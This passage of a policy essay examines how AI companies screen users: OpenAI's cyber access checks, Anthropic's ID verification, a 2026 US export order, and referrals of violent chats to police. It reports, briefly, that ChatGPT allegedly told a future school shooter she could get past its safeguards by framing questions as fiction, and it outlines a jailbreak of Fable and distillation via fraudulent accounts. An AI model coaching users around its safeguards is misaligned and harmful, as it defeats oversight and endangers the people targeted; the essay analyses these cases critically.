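The researcher suspected a bug, perhaps caused by an earlier application to the wrong version of the scheme. A colleague on the same team had gained access after a few tries on different devices, which makes a bug more likely than a deliberate refusal, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell which it was. When applicants get no explanation and cannot appeal, a software fault can keep them out for as long as a real finding against them would.

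By November, OpenAI was allowing some applicants another attempt, but its support staff still could not override decisions or give details of the checks behind them. OpenAI had also found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue users. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. The fault may have let in some people who should not have passed, but honest users among those affected also lost access because of what OpenAI admits was its own mistake.

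In April OpenAI had promised "clear, objective criteria" so that it would not decide arbitrarily who got access. OpenAI could tell an applicant whether the problem was with the passport, the account or the software and still keep some details of its fraud check secret, which is reasonable because fraudsters would use them.

### Cato's eight premises

The Cato Institute argues against laws that would require AI companies to run know-your-customer checks. It breaks the case for such laws into eight premises and disputes all but the first. OpenAI's scheme is voluntary, but many of the objections apply to it too.

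1. Americans are generally free to do business and to decide for themselves what records to keep.
2. Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime. Cato doubts that anyone can separate risky cyber work from the routine kind. It expects a nervous government to draw the line too widely, and companies to avoid security work as a result.
3. Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate. Cato suggests heavier penalties, better-equipped enforcement agencies and better security practice, and says nobody has tested these thoroughly enough to justify moving on to customer checks.
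4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer. Cato replies with the poor record of bank reporting, and predicts that AI companies would report every borderline case to avoid penalties.
5. The screen can pick out wrongdoers precisely. Cato's hospital tester and ransomware crew type the same prompt, so it cannot.
6. Companies will not collect more than they need, or will not misuse it. Cato thinks the records would be dangerous in themselves.
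7. Detection leads to enforcement. Many attackers live where a US subpoena carries little weight, and the agencies are short of staff and money.
8. Enforcement serves the public. Cato expects agencies to go after start-ups, which find compliance hardest, and this would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

The demand for precision is too strict, because an imprecise screen can still justify a response as mild as a switch to a weaker model. The point about foreign attackers also applies less to a company than to a government, because OpenAI can close a foreign ransomware crew's account even though it cannot arrest them.

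Cato is most convincing about the records. A customer's description of its cyber work may reveal its future products or its clients' unpatched security holes. Logs from thousands of customers, stored together, would show which firms are probing which systems and where the weak points are. Cato calls this a honeypot because a hacker or dishonest employee could use it as a list of targets. It also fears that regulators would want the logs kept for five years, as bank records are. Researchers and journalists, it worries, would stop asking how exploits work if they knew someone was keeping a record of it.

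OpenAI's rules increase the risk from stolen logs for the customers with most to lose. Approval under Trusted Access does not include Zero Data Retention, and OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on that option. OpenAI wants to see the work because it is dangerous, and a thief would want the logs for the same reason. By November, GPT-6 Cyber customers could have Zero Data Retention only with an extra system called Private Safety Processing, so OpenAI can, at least in part, combine monitoring with protection against log theft. Some of the risk would exist without any screening, since a company that keeps prompts for other reasons already holds much of the same information.

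### What identity adds to a prompt

The case for trusted access is that checking identity can distinguish a hospital's security tester from a ransomware crew when their prompts look the same. Criminals can lie about their plans more easily than they can fake a passport or an employer. OpenAI argued in its April statement that risk depends on the user and the "trust signals" around them as well as on the model.

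A hypothetical example shows what verification could achieve. Suppose 10,000 people want help with high-risk cyber work, and 100 of them are criminals. Refusing everyone stops the 100 criminals but also turns away 9,900 honest people. Now suppose the company instead uses a check that 95 percent of the honest applicants and 20 percent of the criminals pass. It lets in 9,405 honest people and 20 criminals, and refuses 495 honest people and 80 criminals. This is far better for defenders than refusing everyone, but it gives 20 criminals help they would otherwise not have received. Because 86 percent of the people refused are honest, a failed check is no reason to treat someone as a suspect. Applicants refused by OpenAI can generally keep using its ordinary service.

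The result depends heavily on the 20 percent, which nobody has measured. A passport shows who someone is, but not whether a hospital has hired them to test its network. A ransomware crew could get access through one member with a clean record, or by bribing somebody who has already passed. OpenAI tells customers to work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, but leaves them to check that each action is covered by their agreement with the system's owner. Verification still gives investigators a name to start from, which would put off some criminals. It probably works better for organisations than for individuals, because a company has clients and a reputation that OpenAI can look into.

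Defenders need a way around refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them were running into high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Verification has only partly solved this. In November, Blue users still got standard safeguards on Astra, which was OpenAI's most capable general model when it launched in September. Any approved user could also still get refusals and error messages.

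Cato and OpenAI disagree less than they seem to. Cato's exception for a few early-access partners would cover something like the November release of GPT-6 Cyber. The two disagree about monitoring everyone else, and probably about Daybreak Blue, which is meant for far more people.

### Models that nobody screens

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own hardware. No provider sees the prompts or checks the user's identity, and users can remove the refusals the developer trained in. Someone can avoid screening by moving a project to an open-weight model or by spreading it across several accounts and providers. Cato compares this to a money launderer splitting up cash deposits, though it is easier to do and much harder to catch.

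This limits what OpenAI can achieve, because it can deny attackers only the capabilities its models have beyond those of the best downloadable model. If that lead is small, honest users put up with false alarms for almost no protection, but with a large lead, screening gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. For example, once defenders have written and installed patches for the 948 Linux holes, it no longer matters that an open-weight model may be able to find the same holes a year later.

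That argument gets weaker as open-weight models improve, and OpenAI predicted in February that many cyber-capable models, some of them open-weight, would soon be widely available. Restrictions on any particular model should therefore loosen over time. OpenAI has loosened its restrictions to some extent. On the day it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of Daybreak Red.

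Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Defenders can download the same models, but equal tools may not be enough, because a defender has to find every vulnerability while an attacker needs only one. Researchers whom OpenAI wrongly refuses lose the better tool that was supposed to make up for this.

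Open-weight models strengthen Cato's case against a broad legal duty to screen users. If every provider had to check everyone who did cyber work, people who disliked the checks could switch to models whose use no US company can monitor, and determined criminals would probably switch first. This objection is weaker for a model that has no open-weight equal. Open-weight models also undermine Cato's preferred remedies less than they undermine screening, because a patched hospital network resists the attack whichever model the attacker used. But OpenAI's monitor is likely to flag the kind of work needed to find and patch vulnerabilities.

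## Identity and nationality checks on Claude users

OpenAI asks for identity documents mainly from people who want help with security work. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some ordinary users of its chatbot, Claude, for them too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) called Claude the first major AI chatbot to do this. Two months later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two new models, and the company found it could not tell which users were foreign nationals.

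### What Anthropic asks for

Most users are never asked to verify their identity. A spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* said Anthropic asks in "a small number of cases" where an account's activity looks fraudulent or abusive. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists other times a request may also appear, including when someone uses certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. A user who gets a request therefore can't tell whether Anthropic suspects anything.

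The user has to present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic rejects photocopies, expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital licences on phones. It may also ask for a live selfie to compare with the photo on the document. Someone verifying an organisation must add its legal name, address and registration number.

Persona, which also handles OpenAI's identity checks, collects and stores the images. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the images and how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy the images, train models on them or share them for marketing. It would hand them over if the law required it. In an earlier version of *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic promised that the data would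 stay between the user, Persona and Anthropic. The newer wording replaces Persona with "our fraud prevention partners", which could include other companies.

Someone who fails the check can retake the photo or try a different document, which Anthropic says solves most failures, and can then ask its staff for help. In June the company announced a privacy policy that also provides for these checks. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the policy was for accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let their owners appeal. An identity check is sensible if Anthropic suspects that an account is fake, but knowing a user's name does little to show whether their question about a toxin was malicious.

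Anthropic can still ban users after they pass the check. The earlier help page listed four grounds for this: repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, being under 18, and having created the account from an unsupported location. The newer page gives only repeated violations as an example, so banned users learn less from it. It does offer an appeal to Anthropic's Safeguards team, whereas OpenAI at first offered no appeal to people who failed verification for its cyber scheme.

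In April 2025, OpenAI had introduced a narrower requirement that organisations have someone verify with a government ID before using some of its advanced models through the API. According to The Information, OpenAI bars customers in much the same countries as Anthropic but does not ask them for ID. The Information describes a start-up founder in Beijing who lost access to Anthropic's coding tool and switched to OpenAI's over a weekend.

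### The accounts that copied Claude

Copying is Anthropic's best-documented reason to care who its users are. It does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported countries, wherever the organisation operates, according to AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of getting round these rules. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies often do it with their own models, but Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had done it with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax.

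The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The prompts looked ordinary too. One asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anthropic detected the copying by looking across accounts, where it found shared payment methods, synchronized timing and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. It traced some of the traffic to particular researchers through technical data attached to their requests, and neither step required users to show a passport.

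An identity check might not have stopped the copying. The accounts often came from resellers, who replaced them as Anthropic banned them, and one reseller's network had more than 20,000 running at once. A selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, but it doesn't stop a student from verifying an account with her own passport and then selling the login. RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Claude ID Verification Just Went Live*, a weak source, relays a South China Morning Post report that the resale of verified accounts on Chinese forums jumped within 48 hours of the rollout of ID verification.

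The check raises the price of getting an account. If a reseller had to pay each helper $50 (an invented figure), 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, plus more to replace any that Anthropic closed. If Persona can recognize a face it has seen before, the reseller would also need a different helper for each account. This could slow a copying operation considerably. But someone who wants help with one attack needs only one account, which would cost $50.

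Copying continued after April. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic published a report on September 10 accusing seven Chinese developers of copying. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and more than 23 million between May and July to Moonshot, through 5,400 fake accounts. The Chinese government called the accusations groundless. Since Anthropic was checking only some users, these figures show that selective checks did not end the copying, but they are little evidence of what checking everyone would do.

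### Suspensions after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, Russian users began reporting that Anthropic had suspended their accounts right after they verified their identity. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber who lives in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged the subscriber for another month two days before the suspension. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar suspensions. Nobody has independently confirmed that nationality was the cause, and Anthropic's published rules do not mention Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension.

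Russian users may also have been flagged for how they connect and pay, rather than for their nationality. Claude is not available in Russia, so people there connect through a VPN, which hides their location, and often pay through intermediaries. A lawyer quoted in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* thought Anthropic was targeting these workarounds in general and catching Russians as a side effect. Users in Hong Kong who relied on VPNs lost their accounts at the start of the same month. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that some people passed the check with Russian driving licences.

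The appeals are also weak evidence that Anthropic does not ban people for being Russian. One man told a Russian technology forum that he used Claude from Russia through a VPN and lost his account after showing his passport. According to Mosregtoday's *Забанили после загранпаспорта*, he got it back about three hours after appealing. A writer for AppleInsider.ru had always connected through the same Finnish address and paid with his own Uzbek card, but Anthropic rejected his appeal within three days and called the decision final, without telling him what had looked unusual.

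On this evidence, a blanket ban on Russian passports seems unlikely. A Russian passport may still decide the outcome when Anthropic's software has already flagged a user as possibly connecting from Russia, which would put emigrants who use a VPN for privacy at a disadvantage. The New Zealand case remains unexplained. As with the reports of false flags at OpenAI, nobody knows how many Russians passed the check and had no reason to post about it.

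### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time the following Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter and carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according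 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, unless they counted as lawful residents. A British engineer on a US work visa would have needed a licence, but an Iranian engineer with a green card would not.

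Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The April identity checks didn't help because few users had been through them, and many of those who had could have shown a driving licence, which usually proves residence rather than citizenship. Even a passport can mislead, because someone with two nationalities can choose which passport to show.

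### What the government was worried about

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, said the company understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak for Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code.

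That account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the government has given less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was needed.

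Barring foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, which works just as well for an American. The real aim was probably to take the model off the market for a while. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Export law gave the administration a quick way to do this, but it deals with access by foreigners.

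The government eased the order on June 26, allowing Mythos to return to a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 organisations, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also cleared those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Foreign engineers had been excluded for two weeks because of their nationality, and their access now depended on where they worked.

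On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining export restrictions. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned the next day, after 18 days of controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. These false alarms would affect all users, although the restrictions had been aimed at foreigners.

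### Whether using a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order restricted all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

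The harder problem concerns foreigners inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to them counts as exporting it to their home country. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably be a release, but Fable users receive only its answers. BIS had long left cloud computing outside the export rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not count as a release.

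Commerce's best reply is that giving someone access to a model is not so different from releasing it to them if they can copy much of it by asking it enough questions, a technique called distillation. Anthropic had been saying publicly that rivals were doing this. But export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the US a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare was somewhat more favorable to the government and called the legal framework "at least facially plausible".

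The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, a week before the government withdrew the order. Under *FBI v. Fikre*, withdrawal does not necessarily end such a case if the government remains free to do the same thing again. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal".

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked what threshold of evidence the department had applied, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had first been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem. A suspicion standard would have answered these questions.

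### How little nationality says about a person

Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 80 million are foreign, and 100 users are planning serious attacks, of whom 90 are foreign. (All these numbers are invented.) A foreign user is then more than twice as likely as an American to be an attacker, which sounds like a reason to screen by nationality. To see how strong the evidence is, compare how common foreign nationality (*N*) is among attackers (*H*) and among everyone else:

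$$\frac{P(N \mid H)}{P(N \mid \text{not } H)} \approx \frac{0.90}{0.80} = 1.125$$

Learning that a user is foreign raises the probability that they are an attacker from 1 in a million to 1.125 in a million, a ratio of about 1.125, compared with 900 for the illustrative classifier in the first section. Excluding all foreigners would shut out nearly 890,000 innocent people for each attacker and leave the ten American attackers with full access.

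A narrower list does better. If one country had a million users and 20 of the attackers, its users would be 20 times as likely as average to be attackers, but 49,999 out of every 50,000 would still be harmless. A user flagged over a strange prompt can explain it, and a company with an oversized order can produce its accounts, but users flagged for their nationality have no way to show they are harmless, because nationality is a fact about a group and stays the same whatever a person does. Justice Sotomayor's objection in *Kansas v. Glover*, that suspicion should be based on the particular person, applies fully here.

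The government can argue that export controls use nationality as a legal category, much as alcohol laws use age, without implying suspicion of any individual. The controls keep technology from rival states, which can put pressure on their citizens. China's intelligence law, for instance, requires citizens to assist its intelligence services. This is a fair defence of a rule limited to a few hostile governments and the organisations they control, but it hardly justifies an order that also shut out Canadians. A foreign intelligence service could also get round either rule by using an American's account.

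### Anonymity, missing documents and stolen data

People ask chatbots things they would not ask a colleague or a doctor. An employee may want to know whether her boss's accounting is illegal, and a man may want to know whether his drinking has damaged his liver. If they have to show a passport first, some will not ask. They are put off by the possibility that someone could connect the conversation to their name, so it makes little difference whether anyone at Anthropic reads it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a card to the post office before it would deliver communist literature from abroad. The Court thought many people would go without the literature rather than officially request it.

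Claude was never very anonymous. Subscribers have usually given a name and card number already, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anyone who dislikes the check can use a competitor that does not require it. While the checks stay rare, these points are a good answer to the concern that they discourage people from asking questions. That answer would fail if a law made every provider run checks, especially for people with free accounts under an assumed name. Nobody seems to have measured how many questions Claude's checks have discouraged, which is difficult because unasked questions leave no record.

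A refugee with an expired passport may have only a temporary paper document, which Anthropic does not accept. The company also accepts IDs from most countries but not all. People without an accepted ID are no more dangerous than anyone else, but the check treats a missing document much like a forged one. Letting a known organisation vouch for them would help, as it did for foreign employees in June.

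Discrimination can also arise without a rule that mentions nationality. If software treats a VPN, a foreign card and a Russian passport as separate warning signs, an emigrant may set off all three for the same innocent reason. The June order also created a risk of discrimination in hiring, because an employer who had lost access to Fable might reasonably have wondered whether hiring foreigners was worth the trouble.

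People whose ID photos are stolen can't change their faces as they would a password. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them for age-related appeals. In a less serious incident in early 2026, researchers found part of Persona's website code exposed on a government-authorized server. The exposed material was not customer data, and Persona fixed the problem. Anthropic leaves the images with a specialist and does not copy them, which removes one place they could be stolen from, but also lets thieves target a single company that holds documents for many services.

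### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

The closest US precedent on identity checks before access to speech involves a Texas law that requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of a site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government ID or certain other records. An industry group sued, arguing that the law burdened adults' right to see material that is legal for them.

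In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that single out speech for its content, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied the easier test of intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. He reasoned that a state may keep this material from children, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny. She pointed out that a website, unlike a shop assistant, may keep a record of the ID, which someone could hack or subpoena.

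The ruling on Texas's age-check law would help a state that wanted age checks on sexual chatbots, but it would help much less with screening for dangerous intent. Children have no right to the material Texas restricted, and an identity document can prove a user's age. Adults generally do have a right to ask how a computer virus works, and a passport does not show why they are asking. The Texas law also forbids sites from keeping identifying information, whereas a security check is useful largely because it gives investigators a record of who the user was.

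The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not apply to Anthropic's own checks, but it would apply to a law requiring them and did apply to the June order. Foreigners living in the United States have free speech rights, though foreigners abroad mostly do not. Whether an AI model's answers count as protected speech is unsettled. Legion Legaltech makes a related argument in its complaint, that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Congress has exempted such materials from some sanctions powers, though not expressly from the export statute that Commerce used.

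## The Tumbler Ridge account and reports to police

A company that knows who a user is still has to decide what to do about a violent conversation. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. The company already had her name, email address and rough location, according to a lawsuit the province later filed, which Tom's Hardware describes in *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI had to decide whether to give those details to the police.

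### Eight months between the ban and the shooting

Over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system passed the messages to staff, and about a dozen employees discussed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, says some of the employees urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

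Accounts differ on what the reviewers concluded. In a letter to Canadian ministers, OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) said the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible risk and recommended a referral. Both could be true if the reviewers found the risk credible but the managers did not think it was imminent.

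On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13, and then shot herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the attack. Once her name was public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

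OpenAI gave the chat logs to the RCMP but refused to show them to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. In September, Mother Jones reported some of their alleged contents. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) relays the magazine's claims that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and told Van Rootselaar she could get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If these chats came from the account OpenAI banned, its managers declined to report something much closer to planning than "scenarios" suggests. But they may have come from the second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know existed until after the attack.

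### Target, means and timing

O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, explained how OpenAI had changed its criteria for referring users to police. Under the new criteria, OpenAI can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, means or time for an attack if it sees a "potential risk of imminent violence". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

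OpenAI's official test is still "imminent and credible risk", but the company has relaxed what it accepts as evidence of that risk. US officials similarly kept the words "reasonable suspicion" when they loosened the criteria for the terrorist watchlist after 2009. The new version of OpenAI's test is harder to apply consistently, because reviewers will usually agree on whether a message names a target but may well disagree about a potential risk.

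Some of the loosening may have come before the shooting on February 10, though news reports often present the change as a response to it. OpenAI wrote in the letter that it had changed its protocol over "the past several months" and had consulted the experts "several months ago". If some of the loosening did come first, OpenAI may already have had criteria under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar to police, but not applied them to accounts it had banned earlier. In the letter, OpenAI promises a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated system should be, but it does not promise to review those earlier bans.

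OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the review process. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the risk. Only a small number of cases get that far. Users can appeal against a ban, but the policy mentions no appeal against a referral to the police, and a user who doesn't know about a referral could hardly appeal against it anyway.

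### What the shooting says about the decision in June

A future killer's account can contain little evidence that they will kill. Judging the original decision fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked like Van Rootselaar's in June 2025 and how many of their owners went on to hurt anyone, but OpenAI has not published either number.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 accounts a year contain gun scenarios as disturbing as hers, and two of the users later kill. Referring all 2,000 would give the police two killers and 1,998 people who would never attack anyone, a precision of 0.1 percent. If staff argue over only 50 of those accounts and one of the killers is among them, referring just those 50 raises the precision to 2 percent. The dispute among a dozen employees suggests that this account stood out, and the managers knew about the dispute at the time.

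The attack was also eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew it was coming would have had to say it was not imminent. The managers may therefore have correctly applied a bad test. Requiring imminence makes sense for a therapist, who will see the patient again next week and can act if things get worse. But a company that bans a user expects to see nothing more from that user, so it learns nothing by waiting. This is a good criticism of the June decision, and it does not depend on hindsight.

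It is much less clear whether a report would have saved anyone. British Columbia says in its lawsuit that a single call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". Diab points out that the police already knew the shooter well. They might have just added OpenAI's report to what they already had, or it might have persuaded them to act.

The fact that they knew her is also an argument for a lower bar, because police can combine a report with information that OpenAI lacks. Suppose a conversation like hers is 100 times as common among future attackers as among other users. For a random user with a one-in-a-million chance of planning an attack, the conversation raises the chance to about one in 10,000. Now suppose the police have reasons of their own to put someone's chance at one in 1,000. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence:

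$$\frac{1}{999} \times 100 \approx 0.10 \text{ (odds)}, \quad \text{a probability of about 9 percent}$$

Nine percent is enough to justify police going to someone's home for a careful conversation. But OpenAI can't tell which users the police already know about, so to get the benefit it would have to report many users they don't.

Opinions differ on OpenAI's decision not to alert the police. The Canadian minister Marc Miller called it "an egregious human error", according to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for it in April. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, told BetaKit in *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that OpenAI's high standard for reporting sounded "quite reasonable", though in hindsight a report would have been good.

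### Two hundred referrals and no error rate

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, OpenAI made about one referral for every six million users. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February, which would make the rate about one in 4.5 million.

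Two hundred reports a quarter, spread over many countries, will not overwhelm the police. OpenAI sends far more reports about child exploitation, which US law requires it to report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 of these reports for the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in that period, so OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about violence much more often than governments make such requests.

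OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to news reports of two cases. In one, the authorities in Brazil accuse a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter because what looks like a threat may be part of a story the chatbot was helping a user write.

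The other case involves cyberstalking in South Palm Beach, Florida. Tom's Hardware describes what may be the same case, in which a user named Darren Zhou wrote to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and was sentenced to eight years' probation. His guilty plea makes this the best-supported success so far, but it doesn't show that he would have killed her, and neither case confirms that a referral prevented an attack.

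OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes new restrictions that OpenAI announced at the same time. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. OpenAI has not promised to publish error rates or the outcomes of its referrals. It would need feedback from the police to produce good figures, and US banks have received little feedback of that kind after decades of reporting.

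### Anthropic's reports in the autumn

Anthropic has not published a total for the referrals it makes to police on its own initiative. Its report on government requests does not count them, so what is known about them comes from police and journalists.

In August the FBI alerted police in San Antonio, Texas, to questions in "an Anthropic AI chat" about a shooting at a nearby elementary school, and the police arrested a 22-year-old man. On the Friday of that week, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking. By early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. According to The American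 Prospect, Anthropic refused to show them the messages, citing an internal policy. Officers therefore had to respond to the threat without the best evidence of whether it was serious.

The closest thing to a confirmed false alarm came from South Korea. On November 24 a man in his forties, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic told the FBI, the FBI told the Korean police, and investigators traced the man's internet address to a flat in Namyangju, near Seoul. On December 2 officers searched the flat for explosives. A tactical unit also went "in case of an emergency", according to The Straits Times' *Police raid South Korean man’s home over threat to Claude AI chatbot*. Officers found nothing dangerous, and the man told police he had been "just swearing at it as a joke". The Straits Times reports that the police closed the case,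 while IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) says they were still considering charges on the day of the search.

Whether that report was wrongful depends on what a referral is supposed to establish. The man did write a bomb threat, which probably meets the good-faith test in Anthropic's privacy policy. But as a prediction of violence, the report seems to have been wrong. The delay also makes it harder to defend as an emergency measure. Anthropic reportedly contacted the FBI at once, but the search came eight days after the message, and a real bomber could have flown to California by then.

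In both the San Francisco and the Korean case, the user threatened Anthropic or its staff, so the company was judging the credibility of threats against itself and had an obvious reason to err on the side of calling the police. It also had reason to be afraid. Days after the San Francisco messages, guards reportedly stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies specify what it may disclose but not what threshold its reviewers apply or how quickly they must act. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it tracks worrying users over time through a "person-of-interest process". That could catch someone like Van Rootselaar, who became more dangerous over months, but it also means Anthropic keeps its own watchlist, with no published rules for adding or removing people.

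### People in distress, and things said in confidence

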